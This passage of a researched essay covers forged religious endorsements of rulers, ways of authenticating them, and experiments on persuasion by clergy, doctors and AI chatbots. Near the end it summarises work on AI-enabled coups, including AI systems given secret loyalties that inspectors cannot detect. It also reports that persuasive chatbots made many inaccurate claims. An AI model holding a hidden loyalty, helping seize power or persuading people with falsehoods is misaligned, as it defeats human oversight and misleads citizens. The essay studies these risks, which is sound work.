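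The material probably helped Traoré less at home. Much of it was in English, whereas Burkina Faso is largely French-speaking, and most posts about him tend to come from other countries, according to ISS's *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*. Mathieu Pellerin of the International Crisis Group told France 24 that Traoré had become popular abroad while his support at home seemed to be eroding. Some of the political effect may have been on other governments. Lowy Institute's *How Burkina Faso's strongman became Indo-Pacific's unlikely hero* describes opposition accounts in Indonesia and Papua New Guinea using a fabricated Traoré speech to criticise their own leaders.

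### What forgeries do to a genuine condemnation

Forgers can fake criticism as well as praise. Modern Ghana's *How a disinformation network is destabilising* describes online profiles that spread false stories against the military governments of the Sahel. According to Facebook, most of the pages are based in Côte d'Ivoire, but investigators could not establish who ran them.

Forgeries can make an honest speaker's real statements much less informative. In the earlier example, the bishops condemned 200 of 500 stolen elections and 10 of 500 honest ones, so a voter who heard a condemnation should have raised her estimate that the election was stolen from 50% to about 95%. Suppose that forged condemnations, which nobody can tell from real ones, now circulate in 30% of all elections, stolen or honest. Where the bishops say nothing, forgers supply a condemnation in 90 stolen elections (30% of 300)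 and 147 honest ones (30% of 490). The voter now hears a condemnation in 290 stolen elections and 157 honest ones, so she should raise her estimate only to 290 ÷ 447, or about 65%.

| Forgeries | Estimate of fraud after an apparently genuine condemnation | Estimate if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 38% |
| In 30% of elections, and nobody can spot them | 65% | 38% |
| In 30% of elections, and voters spot four in five | 85% | 38% |

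The bishops are as careful as they were before, but a condemnation attributed to them is now much weaker evidence of theft. By Bayes' rule, it used to multiply the odds of theft by 20 and now multiplies them by about 1.8. A voter who has never heard of forgeries would still be 95% sure of theft after hearing a condemnation, but she would be wrong 35% of the time instead of 5%.

Once people know that false condemnations circulate, a government can dismiss a real one as another fake, even if its opponents made the forgeries. Forged praise, however, can hurt a ruler. If Pope Leo ever did praise Traoré, people who remembered the forged speech of May 2025 would have good reason to doubt that the praise was real.

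### How authentication helps and where it fails

Authentication lets the voter separate the bishops' 210 real condemnations from the 237 forgeries. A real condemnation again raises her estimate to 95%. When she discovers a forgery, her estimate falls to 38%, below where she started, because she has learned that the bishops kept silent.

The simplest way to check a statement is to look on the church's official website, as the Vatican recommended. This works best if the church publishes everything there, since a missing text is then probably false. Cardinal Sin's radio appeals in 1986 were genuine but would have failed this test. People also have to be suspicious enough to look, and the papal video had almost a million views two days before the Vatican's warning. Governments can block websites and silence the journalists who pass on corrections. In Burkina Faso the junta has suspended independent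 media, and in May 2026 the regulator took the French channel TV5Monde off the air, according to Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso’s Junta Escalates Attack on Information* (2026). A website also shows only what the people who control it post, as Sudan's professionals learned when dissidents took over their page.

A statement read from the pulpit is much harder to fake. A forger would need hundreds of priests to join in, and parishioners know their own priest's face and voice. Hearing the statement together also creates common knowledge, which a private visit to a website does not. But this method is slow, reaches only people at Mass, and depends on priests who are willing to read the text. A patriot priest could leave it out. Priests also need a safe way to receive the statement, or a forger could deceive them.

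Digital signatures could protect recordings that travel by phone. A bishops' conference would keep a secret key, a long number that its software combines with a video file to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that the conference had signed the file and that nobody had changed it since. Only the honest speaker would have to sign, whereas YouTube's label relied on the maker of a fake to disclose it. But a copy filmed from a screen or compressed for WhatsApp loses its valid signature, so an unsigned clip might still be genuine. The method helps only if phones check signatures automatically and people expect to see them.

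All three methods establish where a statement came from, but not whether the speaker was free. The loyalty oath that Poland's bishops took in December 1953 was authentic but not freely given, and a government that arrests a bishop can make him sign a video. Authentication also has little effect on viewers who know a video is fake and enjoy it.

### Real people, AI-written messages

Propagandists can also work without forging anyone's identity. *Puppets or partners* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for campaigns in which many real people post AI-written messages on their own accounts, under central direction. An organiser sends participants an instruction through an app, such as to oppose a tax bill. Software analyses each participant's earlier posts and writes a different message for each in a similar style, which the participant approves with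 a couple of taps. The software then tracks which messages do well and adjusts the next round.

Parts of this system are already on sale. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting that LogiVote, a platform that writes individual comments for supporters to post, has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Older campaigns were easier to detect because participants tended to repeat themselves. In 2025 researchers found 165 Facebook accounts using identical messages to spread a false story that Russia had sent special forces to protect Traoré. If AI had written a different version for each account, the researchers would not have had identical wording as a clue.

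The deception misleads people about how many others have reached a judgement independently. Suppose a friend has a 60% chance of praising a good government and a 40% chance of praising a bad one. If five friends praise the government independently, a listener who began 50% confident that it is good should become about 88% confident. If all five are passing on the view of one organiser who is no better informed than a friend, she should reach only 60%. If the organiser works for the government and would praise it either way, she should stay at 50%. A signature on each message would not help her, because each friend really did post it.

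The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires organisations to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it, and a participant's quick approval might count as a review. Kunst and colleagues propose regulating the companies that run the apps and requiring them to register as political committees.

Kunst and colleagues also consider an argument for the technique. Dissidents could use it to publish thousands of messages at once, so that the police could not punish everyone, and it could help people who write badly make themselves heard. But a government could use the same system to stage displays of loyalty. The researchers do not claim to have shown that such campaigns change opinions. Traoré's Rapid Communication Intervention Battalions already coordinate real activists, according to Human Rights Watch, but nobody has shown that AI writes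 their posts.

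## Experiments on whose word persuades: clergy, doctors and chatbots

The forged speech of May 2025 could help Traoré only if a pope's praise affects what people think. It is usually hard to tell how much one statement contributed to a government's fall, because strikes, mutinies and foreign pressure tend to come at the same time. Statistical studies and experiments can better isolate the effect of an endorsement by comparing people who heard it with similar people who did not. Most of the studies below concern elections, vaccines and policies, and most took place in democracies. Since 2025 some of the largest have tested chatbots, which have no person's reputation to support their arguments.

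### Catholic bishops and the Nazi vote

The Nazi party won 2.6% of the German vote in 1928 and 18.3% in September 1930. The Catholic bishops then forbade believers to join it or vote for it, and threatened to excommunicate those who disobeyed. The Catholic Church supported its traditional ally, the Centre Party, while the Protestant church stayed neutral. In November 1932, at the last fully free election, the Nazis won 33.1% of the vote. Spenkuch and Tillmann (2014), in *Elite Influence?*, estimate that Catholics were about 28 percentage points less likely than Protestants to vote Nazi in that election.

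Catholic and Protestant districts differed in more than religion, so Spenkuch and Tillmann looked for a cause of religious differences that was unrelated to conditions in the 1930s. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 had let each German prince choose his subjects' religion, and those choices still shaped the religious map in 1932, though the princes cannot have been reacting to modern unemployment or farm prices. Spenkuch and Tillmann used the princes' choices to predict how Catholic each county would be, then compared the prediction with the Nazi vote. This method misleads if a prince's choice also affected the Nazi vote in some other way, such as through schooling or trade. They calculate that such a direct effect would have to exceed about 12.5 points before the evidence for an effect of religion disappeared.

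The comparison shows that being Catholic mattered, but not that the bishops' warnings did. Better evidence on the warnings comes from places where a local priest contradicted them. The historian Kevin Spicer identified 138 Catholic priests who joined the Nazi party or openly sympathised with it. According to *Article Note* (Spencer 2020), a summary of the published version of the research, the gap between Protestant and Catholic support for the Nazis was 32% to 41% narrower in communities near one of these priests. In 1924 the gap had been just as wide there as elsewhere, so Catholics in those communities had not always leaned towards the Nazis. Similarly, Nalepa and Pop-Eleches found that Polish churchgoers were less hostile to the communists in provinces with many patriot priests.

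But the priests may have followed their parishioners. A priest whose village had moved towards the Nazis after 1924 might have found it easier to say in public what he already thought. The village-level results also come mainly from the election of March 1933, when the Nazis were already arresting their opponents.

It is also unclear whether the bishops changed anyone's opinion of the Nazis or only made it costly to vote for them. Spenkuch and Tillmann's own model is about cost. Each voter has a political position *t*, each party has a position *x*, and the voter's satisfaction g(*x* − *t*) falls as the distance between them grows. A Protestant simply picks the nearest party. A Catholic who votes for any party except the Centre also pays a penalty, λ, which stands for stigma or punishment by the church:

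Catholic's satisfaction = g(*x* − *t*) − λ, with λ counted as zero for a Centre vote

The model helps to explain why Catholics were as likely as Protestants to vote Communist, even though the church also warned constantly against socialism. In an invented example, the Communists stand at 0, the Centre at 0.6 and the Nazis at 1, voters dislike distance in proportion to its square, and the penalty is 0.15. A Catholic at 0.95 loses 0.0025 by voting Nazi and 0.1225 by voting for the Centre. The difference of 0.12 is less than the penalty, so she votes for the Centre. A Catholic at 0.05 loses 0.0025 by voting Communist and 0.3025 by voting for the Centre. The difference of 0.30 is more than the penalty, so he votes Communist. Whether the church can steer a group of voters therefore depends on whether it can offer them a tolerable alternative. Filipino bishops had such an alternative in 1986, when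 the opposition had united behind Aquino.

In March 1933 the German bishops dropped their opposition to Hitler and took a position favourable to him. *Who voted (and didn’t) for Hitler, and why?* (Spenkuch and Tillmann, 2017) reports that ordinary Catholics' relative resistance then crumbled as well. If the bishops had convinced Catholics that Nazism was wrong, we would expect that belief to outlast the bishops' instruction. The quick change looks more like obedience, or relief from the penalty. But Hitler also controlled the police by then, which gave Catholics new reasons to conform that had nothing to do with the bishops.

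Religious life in general may have mattered too. *From the Death of God to the Rise of Hitler* (Becker and Voth, 2022) finds more support for the Nazis where Christianity had only shallow roots. Spenkuch and Tillmann still found the gap between Catholics and Protestants after taking church attendance into account, so both explanations may be partly right.

### What Czech doctors thought of a vaccine

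A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors in February 2021 through the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country has to join. Of these doctors, 89% trusted the approved Covid-19 vaccines. The researchers then asked 2,101 members of the public to guess the figure. The average guess was 61% and the most common was 50%. The researchers suspect that people guessed too low because journalists had given sceptical doctors as much time as enthusiastic ones.

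The researchers showed about half of the 2,101 people, chosen at random, three charts of what the doctors had said. Two weeks later, this group estimated that the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines was 5 percentage points higher than the other group did. Its members were also about 3 points more likely to intend to get vaccinated. The researchers questioned both groups repeatedly until November and found a lasting increase in vaccination among those who had seen the charts.

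These effects are small. The average participant initially underestimated the true figure by 28 points, and the charts closed less than a fifth of that gap. The vaccination data were self-reported, though the rate in the sample closely matched the national one. Only 24% of the doctors contacted had answered the survey, but they resembled the profession as a whole, and 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated. The experiment's main strength is that it tracked people's behavior for months after a single message.

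*Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, based on studies from December 2021, was less encouraging. It found that people who thought experts agreed about vaccination were more likely to support it, but not that this belief caused their support. The timing may explain the difference. Only 9% of the Czech sample had been vaccinated when they saw the charts, whereas by December most people in rich countries had made up their minds. If so, a profession's verdict on a ruler would also have most influence before people have publicly taken a side.

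The Czech study identifies an advantage that a professional association has over a single famous doctor, which is that it can count its members and tell the public how many of them agree, as Chile's engineers could in 1972. But a vaccine is a medical question, and doctors have no special knowledge of who should govern. The Czech results don't show whether people would have followed the doctors on that subject.

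### Newspapers and clerics with known loyalties

Greif and Rubin's theory implies that an endorsement should persuade more when the speaker might easily have withheld it. American newspapers offer a way to test this, because readers usually know which party a paper favours. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, used large surveys from the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns that asked people which newspaper they read and whom they planned to vote for. Readers were more likely to support the recommended candidate after their paper published its endorsement.

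Most of the influence came from endorsements that broke with a paper's usual loyalties, as we would expect from the earlier example of the bishops and the opposition party. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election study shows* (2008), an expected endorsement changed less than 1% of voters' preferences, while a surprising one changed up to 3%. Readers may not have been reasoning about bias, however. A left-leaning paper may endorse a Republican because the Democrat is unusually weak, and readers may have noticed the weakness themselves. The percentages are also modest for a paper that many people had read daily for years.

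A legitimator may lose some of its authority when it speaks about politics. In *Preaching Politics*, Williamson, Yildirim and colleagues (2022) asked more than 12,000 Sunni Muslims in eleven Middle Eastern countries about imaginary clerics, varying the clerics' traits at random to isolate the effect of political involvement. Political involvement reduced a cleric's religious authority, contrary to the common view that Islam makes no distinction between religion and politics.

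Respondents have no history with an imaginary cleric described in a few lines, so real preachers may lose more or less authority than imaginary ones. Yildirim also oversaw a survey of nearly 16,500 people in twelve countries about 82 real religious leaders, according to Rice University (2019). Although such a survey can measure whom people trust, it cannot establish whether politics caused the trust or distrust, because the leaders' politics were not randomly assigned.

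Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023) report in *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public* that institutions lose trust by becoming political, even among people who share their politics. This may partly explain why the Polish bishops lost approval after 1989. It also gives a church a reason to save its condemnations for the worst cases.

An experiment in Afghanistan suggests that a cleric's status alone does not always persuade people. In *Clerics and Scriptures*, Condra, Isaqzadeh and Linardi separated the influence of a cleric's status from that of the scripture he used to justify his request. People with formal education seemed less receptive to status alone. In 1986 the Philippine bishops gave Catholics their reasons instead of relying only on their status.

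### Chatbots that argue about policies and candidates

Software can't risk a position by speaking out, and it has no reputation to lend unless it imitates someone, so it has to persuade by argument. In an early experiment, Goldstein and colleagues found that articles written by GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, persuaded Americans almost as well as real covert propaganda did. More recent research has moved from articles to conversations.

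In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. Those who talked to the typical persuasive model moved 9.4 points further than a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained.

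The researchers varied many features of the models to test what made them persuasive. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than either. Giving the model information about the listener added less than one point, which is surprising given how much people worry about personalised propaganda.

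Training mattered more. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change a participant's mind the most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model of the time. A government could therefore get a fairly persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's help.

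The most persuasive settings also produced more falsehoods. Fact-checking rated 19% of 466,769 claims inaccurate. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points. It made about 22 checkable claims in a typical conversation, and roughly 30% of them were inaccurate. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. Making many claims did help, but a chatbot defending a ruler with a poor record would have fewer true ones to make.

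*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a second study from 2025, by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 or 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the change lasted a month. Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. People who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved most, by up to about 4 points. Science in Poland attributes this larger shift to the pro-Harris chatbot, but Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* attributes it to the pro-Trump one.

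A 3-point shift on such a scale does not mean 3% of people changed their vote. Science News reports that the chatbots seldom changed how anyone planned to vote and mostly made people feel a little warmer towards a candidate they opposed. David Rand, a senior member of the team, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect". Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and in all three countries studied the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

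The size of the effect depended heavily on the subject. Among more than 1,500 Canadians it was nearly three times as large as in the United States, and it fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbot from citing facts. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, it reached double figures. Opinions of Trump and Harris were probably harder to move because Americans already knew so much about them. A president who has governed for twenty years is at least as familiar, so the result for Trump and Harris may be a better guide than the larger policy figures to what a chatbot could do for such a ruler.

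### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. The first three of its four studies asked British participants about ten policies without telling them whether they were writing to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Most of these groups could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

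| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral conversation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI restricted to human speed and message length | about 10 points |
| AI without restrictions | about 13 points |

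No individual human did reliably better than the AI. Its advantage seems to come from how much it said. A typical AI reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied.

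The effects had mostly faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Nobody has yet shown whether regular conversations would sustain the effect, which would matter to a government with its own chatbot.

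The participants did not know who the debaters were, so the debaters' championship wins could not make them more persuasive. By contrast, Cardinal Sin's 1986 radio appeal contained hardly any evidence, but listeners knew him and his office. The experiment shows that an AI can be more persuasive in writing than the best human advocates. It does not compare an AI with a legitimator, and the researchers acknowledge that the AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts.

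### From opinions to petitions and donations

A crowd or a strike matters more to a government than a changed opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked chatbots to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Signing required participants to go to a separate website and enter their names and email addresses. A conversation made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

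The chatbots that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second, a chatbot told to give information about the issue was among the best at changing views and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine several techniques, including helping people plan when and how to act, raised signing by 23.7 points.

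The explanation seems to be that the two effects fell on different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. In Granovetter's terms, the chatbot lowered sympathisers' thresholds for acting. The Philippine bishops and the Sudanese professionals did something closer to this than to changing minds about a policy, because many of their listeners had already turned against the ruler.

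Donations showed a similar effect. In the last study of the debaters' series, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

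British participants lose very little by signing a petition or giving a few pence. People who joined a demonstration in Minsk or Khartoum risked prison or death, and a private conversation with a chatbot could not have shown them how many others would come.

### AI labels, warnings of bias and robot preachers

The evidence so far suggests that a law requiring labels on AI-written messages would not lead people to discount them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labels did not reduce the persuasive effect of AI messages. In one such experiment, Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy and told some that an AI had written it and others that a human expert had. Most believed what they were told, but the label made no measurable difference to how much their opinions changed.

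Older research found similar results. A review of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found no difference between human and AI communicators in their effect on attitudes or behaviour, though the AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. A belief that machines are neutral doesn't seem to explain why AI persuades people. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought it was human.

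A warning that an AI is politically biased reduces its persuasiveness more than a label does. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT that tried to correct it. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training had favoured sources close to the party they opposed. The strongest warning also showed a picture of the head of OpenAI with a politician from that party.

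Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale of 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one, so the warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 28%. Among firm believers, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% with the strongest one. Warned participants wrote more to the chatbot and argued with it more than unwarned participants did.

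An endorsement would probably suffer more from the same warning. A listener can judge an argument about tax cuts for herself, even if she dislikes its source. When a bishops' conference declares that an election was fraudulent, she has to rely on its honesty and knowledge, so if she stops trusting the bishops, she has little reason to believe the declaration. The warning took up one screen and was about ChatGPT, a familiar commercial product. Belarusians or Nicaraguans who knew that their government ran a chatbot might distrust it far more.

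In religion, people do seem to care whether the speaker is human. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson et al., 2023) studied visitors to a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives sermons. Visitors who had heard the robot found their preacher less credible, and donated less, than visitors who had heard a human priest. The results were similar at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where 239 people heard the same sermon from either a priest or a robot. American Christians also found a written sermon less credible when told that an AI had composed it, apparently because they doubted that a machine could think or feel as a person does.

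These results can be reconciled with the research on labels. An argument about a policy can be correct whoever makes it, but a congregation expects a preacher to believe the sermon and live by it. A robot cannot give up anything for its faith, so its sermon is cheap talk in Greif and Rubin's sense. The robots were also novelties, and people may get used to them. The studies looked at religious commitment, so they don't show whether a robot's blessing would add to a president's legitimacy.

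### No measure of the right to rule

None of these studies measured whether people think a ruler has the right to govern. The German research counted votes for a party, the Czech experiment dealt with vaccination, and the chatbot experiments dealt with policies, candidates, petitions and donations. Support for a candidate is different from accepting her right to govern, since an American could rate Harris at 20 out of 100 and still accept her as president if she won. Williamson and colleagues worked in countries with authoritarian governments, but they measured the authority of clerics. The experiments on election monitors in Turkey and Kenya came closer, because participants judged whether an election had been fair. But those elections were imaginary, and participants didn't have to say anything about their real president.

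Because the methods differ, it is also unwise to compare the size of the effect on the Nazi vote with the size of the chatbot effects. German Catholics heard the church's warnings for more than two years, from priests they knew, among neighbours who heard them too, and then cast a real vote. Participants in the chatbot studies were paid to spend a few minutes in a private conversation, of a kind few people would choose to have with their government, and then changed a rating.

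A better experiment would take place in an autocracy and compare the effects of the same verdict on the ruler when it comes from a familiar cleric, a professional association, an official body or a chatbot. It would also ask participants what share of their neighbours accept the ruler, since people may join a protest because of what they think others believe. And it would have to deal with fear, because people who hide their opinions from their neighbours are unlikely to reveal them to an interviewer.

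The list experiment is one way to protect participants. Suppose half of them see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with, and the average is 1.5. The other half see the same three plus "The president has the right to govern", and their average is 2.1. The difference of 0.6 implies that about 60% agree with the fourth statement, though no interviewer knows which participants do. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With typical variation in the answers, a researcher would need roughly 11,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that a speaker had changed this percentage by ten points, and about 120,000 to detect a change of three. The largest of the chatbot experiments had 77,000 participants, all in Britain.

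A government chatbot would be even harder to study. People who suspect that the police can read the conversation have good reason to pretend that the chatbot has persuaded them, and both the government and the researchers might then believe them.

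## Could AI replace human legitimators, or make them unnecessary?

Chatbots can change opinions and forgers can imitate a pope, but a ruler might still need real bishops and doctors. Some writers expect AI to persuade citizens so well that rulers will no longer need anyone's endorsement. Others expect it to make every endorsement doubtful, or to do so much of a state's work that rulers can stop caring what people believe. Still others reject all three predictions because they think legitimacy depends on people who can suffer for what they say. No government has yet used AI on the scale these writers imagine, so the best way to test their predictions is to apply them to past events in Manila, Khartoum and Minsk.

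### Persuading citizens one at a time

The political scientist Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, imagines a European country in 2029 where a well-funded AI model drafts a law for the mass deportation of migrants, organises the collection of signatures and wins the referendum with 58% of the vote. Such a campaign could give every voter a different argument. A pensioner might hear that immigration threatens pensions, while a young environmentalist might see a video linking overpopulation to ecological damage. Altman is writing about laws that citizens propose in democracies, but a president could use the same method to win support for himself and would then have less need for church leaders' endorsement.

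The experiments support only part of this. Chatbots changed people's opinions a good deal on unfamiliar policies but much less on Trump and Harris, and having information about the listener hardly made them more persuasive.

Altman complains that voters who each get their own argument are no longer taking part in the same debate. This is bad for democracy, but it also makes private persuasion less useful to a ruler, because a woman whom a chatbot has won over does not know whether it has won over her neighbours. In Kuran's terms, her private position *x* has changed, but her estimate of the opposition's size, *S*, has not. She may accept the president and still expect everyone else to desert him at the first sign of trouble, which would give her a reason to desert him as well. The chatbot could tell her that most of her neighbours support him, but she would have little reason to believe a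 chatbot that he controls.

A ruler could try to solve this problem by holding a vote, which turns private opinions into a public number. Altman describes two quick votes. In 2025, Hungary's government took weeks to organise a consultation on Ukraine's entry to the European Union, and used the result to claim a popular mandate for its veto. In November 2024, Qatar asked its citizens to approve abolishing elections to its legislative council, and 90.6% of voters agreed.

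But people have to believe the vote count. Marcos had an official count in 1986, and Filipinos turned to NAMFREL and the bishops to learn whether it was honest. A ruler who used AI to persuade citizens and then counted their votes would still need somebody trustworthy to vouch for the count. Direct persuasion could therefore reduce what a ruler needs from legitimators, but it probably would not replace them.

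### Making every endorsement doubtful

A less ambitious ruler could leave people's opinions alone and just keep critics from being heard or believed. In Altman's scenario, thousands of invented mothers, retired soldiers and unemployed workers argue online in perfect local dialect. Unions and community groups cannot keep up, because software can produce a million messages while they are still arranging a press conference. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay from Georgetown University's security studies review, predicts that people who are used to fakes will dismiss even true reports against a regime.

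AI-made posts could weaken a condemnation by drowning it out, even if nobody forges anything or attacks the speaker's honesty. Suppose the bishops in the earlier example condemn an election, but so many AI-made posts fill the news that only one voter in five notices. That voter becomes 95% sure of fraud, while the other four assume the bishops said nothing and drop to 38%. Average suspicion is then 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 38%, or about 49%, barely below the initial 50%.

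The main objection is that trustworthy sources become more valuable when they are scarce. A bishops' conference that can prove its statements are genuine regains its full influence with anyone who hears them, and people who have given up on social media may look for such a source. Altman warns that new models can already remove or alter the digital marks that identify AI-made content, and that people may eventually be unable to tell whether anything online comes from a human. That danger is real for strangers on the internet, but parishioners know their priest is human because they meet him in person.

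This kind of scarcity favours old organisations with buildings, members and regular meetings. The Sudanese Professionals Association was almost unknown until the uprising and reached most people through a Facebook page. A similar group starting today among thousands of convincing imitations might never become known. The organisations that survived would be the ones a government could most easily find, and Ortega weakened Nicaragua's bishops' conference by exiling only four bishops. A flood of imitations could therefore help a ruler even if it made each remaining organisation's word carry more weight.

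Altman suggests a compulsory delay between a proposal qualifying for a vote and the vote itself. This would give slow organisations, such as a bishops' conference, time to confer and agree on a text, but a ruler who benefits from haste has no reason to allow it.

### Machines that do the work and the policing

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states look after their citizens mainly because they need them. Governments want educated workers to tax and willing soldiers to defend them. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services with people, who can refuse an order. If AI produced most of the wealth, ran the offices and policed the streets, states would need their citizens less. The paper compares such a state to one that lives on oil revenue and so depends less on its taxpayers. It adds that AI officials, if the ruler could control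 them, would not build up their own power or object on grounds of conscience. Hardly anyone in such a state would be in a position to act on an appeal to conscience like the one the Philippine bishops made in 1986.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, applies this reasoning to a small group that wants to seize or keep power. Leaders have always needed many people to cooperate in a coup, and AI could remove that need. A head of state might have military AI systems built to obey only him. Someone at an AI company might give a system a secret loyalty that inspectors could not detect. Or a few people might gain sole access to the most capable systems and use them for planning or cyberattacks before anyone else could respond.

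Greif and Rubin's theory suggests that AI would erode legitimators' bargaining power gradually, because the concessions a ruler will make for an endorsement depend on how much force costs. In a hypothetical country with a million taxpayers, 400,000 pay only after an inspector visits if the church doesn't support the ruler, but only 100,000 do if it does. If each visit costs $50, the endorsement saves $15 million a year, and the ruler should be willing to give up policies worth almost that much to get it. If software can do the same check for $1, the endorsement saves only $300,000, so the church can still get concessions for it, but very small ones.

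However, people other than taxpayers decided the earlier cases by giving or withholding their cooperation. The table lists these people, with an assessment of whether a heavily automated state would still need them.

| Whose cooperation mattered | Example | In a heavily automated state |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers facing a crowd | Marines in Manila, 1986; soldiers at the Khartoum sit-in, 2019 | Needed much less |
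| Commanders choosing a side | Enrile and Ramos, 1986 | Needed if they can direct the machines |
| People who run technical systems | The election commission's computer operators, 1986; Belarusian television engineers, 2020 | A few needed to maintain and secure the software |
| Public employees in general | Myanmar's doctors and teachers, 2021 | Needed much less |
| Foreign governments | The United States in 1986 | Still needed for trade, arms and chips |

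The first row matters most because General Tadiar's marines and the soldiers in Khartoum met the people they might have had to kill. A machine would not be moved by nuns with rosaries. Each remaining commander or technician would have more power than before, since a single engineer might be able to stop an operation that once took a whole battalion's refusal to stop. A condemnation could still reach them, but they would be few enough for a ruler to choose, pay and watch closely, and they might work far from any crowd. If a system already had a secret loyalty, even persuading them might achieve nothing.

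There are two reasons to doubt that rulers will reach this point soon. First, technological progress may be uneven. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for assuming that it continues without interruption. If it doesn't, machines could do part of the police's work for many years while people do the rest. Second, the soldiers and officials whom the machines will replace have to cooperate while the machines are bought, installed and tested, so their opinion of the ruler matters a great deal during the change, even if it matters little afterwards. Legitimators would then have to speak early, which they seldom do. The Philippine bishops, for example, took more than thirteen years to reach their verdict on Marcos.

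The comparison with oil states also counts against the idea that rulers would lose all interest in legitimacy. Saudi Arabia has long paid for a large religious establishment, although it could finance itself without much taxation. But its rulers also rely on human soldiers, who may care what clerics think, so the example does not show what a ruler with an automated army would do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to prevent that situation with rules against AI systems that help with coups, and by having several independent bodies share access to the most powerful systems. Legitimators would then still have people to influence, because the ruler would have to keep several people's agreement.

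### Whether a legitimator has to be able to suffer

Pope Leo XIV comes closest to the view that only people can do this work, although his message on AI and communication, *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (Leo XIV, 2026), does not mention rulers or elections. He argues that a face and a voice belong to one unrepeatable person, and that AI systems imitate responsibility and friendship without having either. He therefore calls the problem "not technological, but anthropological", meaning that it concerns what people are. The Vatican's announcement of the message's subject, *Theme for the 60th World Day of Social Communications 2026* (Dicastery for Communication, 2025), similarly says that such tools cannot replace human empathy and moral responsibility. The pope has experienced the problem himself, since forgers had used his face to praise Traoré. His church also has an interest here, because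 it would lose influence if people accepted machines as moral authorities.

His argument leads easily to Greif and Rubin's point about costly signals. A chatbot cannot prove its sincerity by going to prison, as Bishop Álvarez did.

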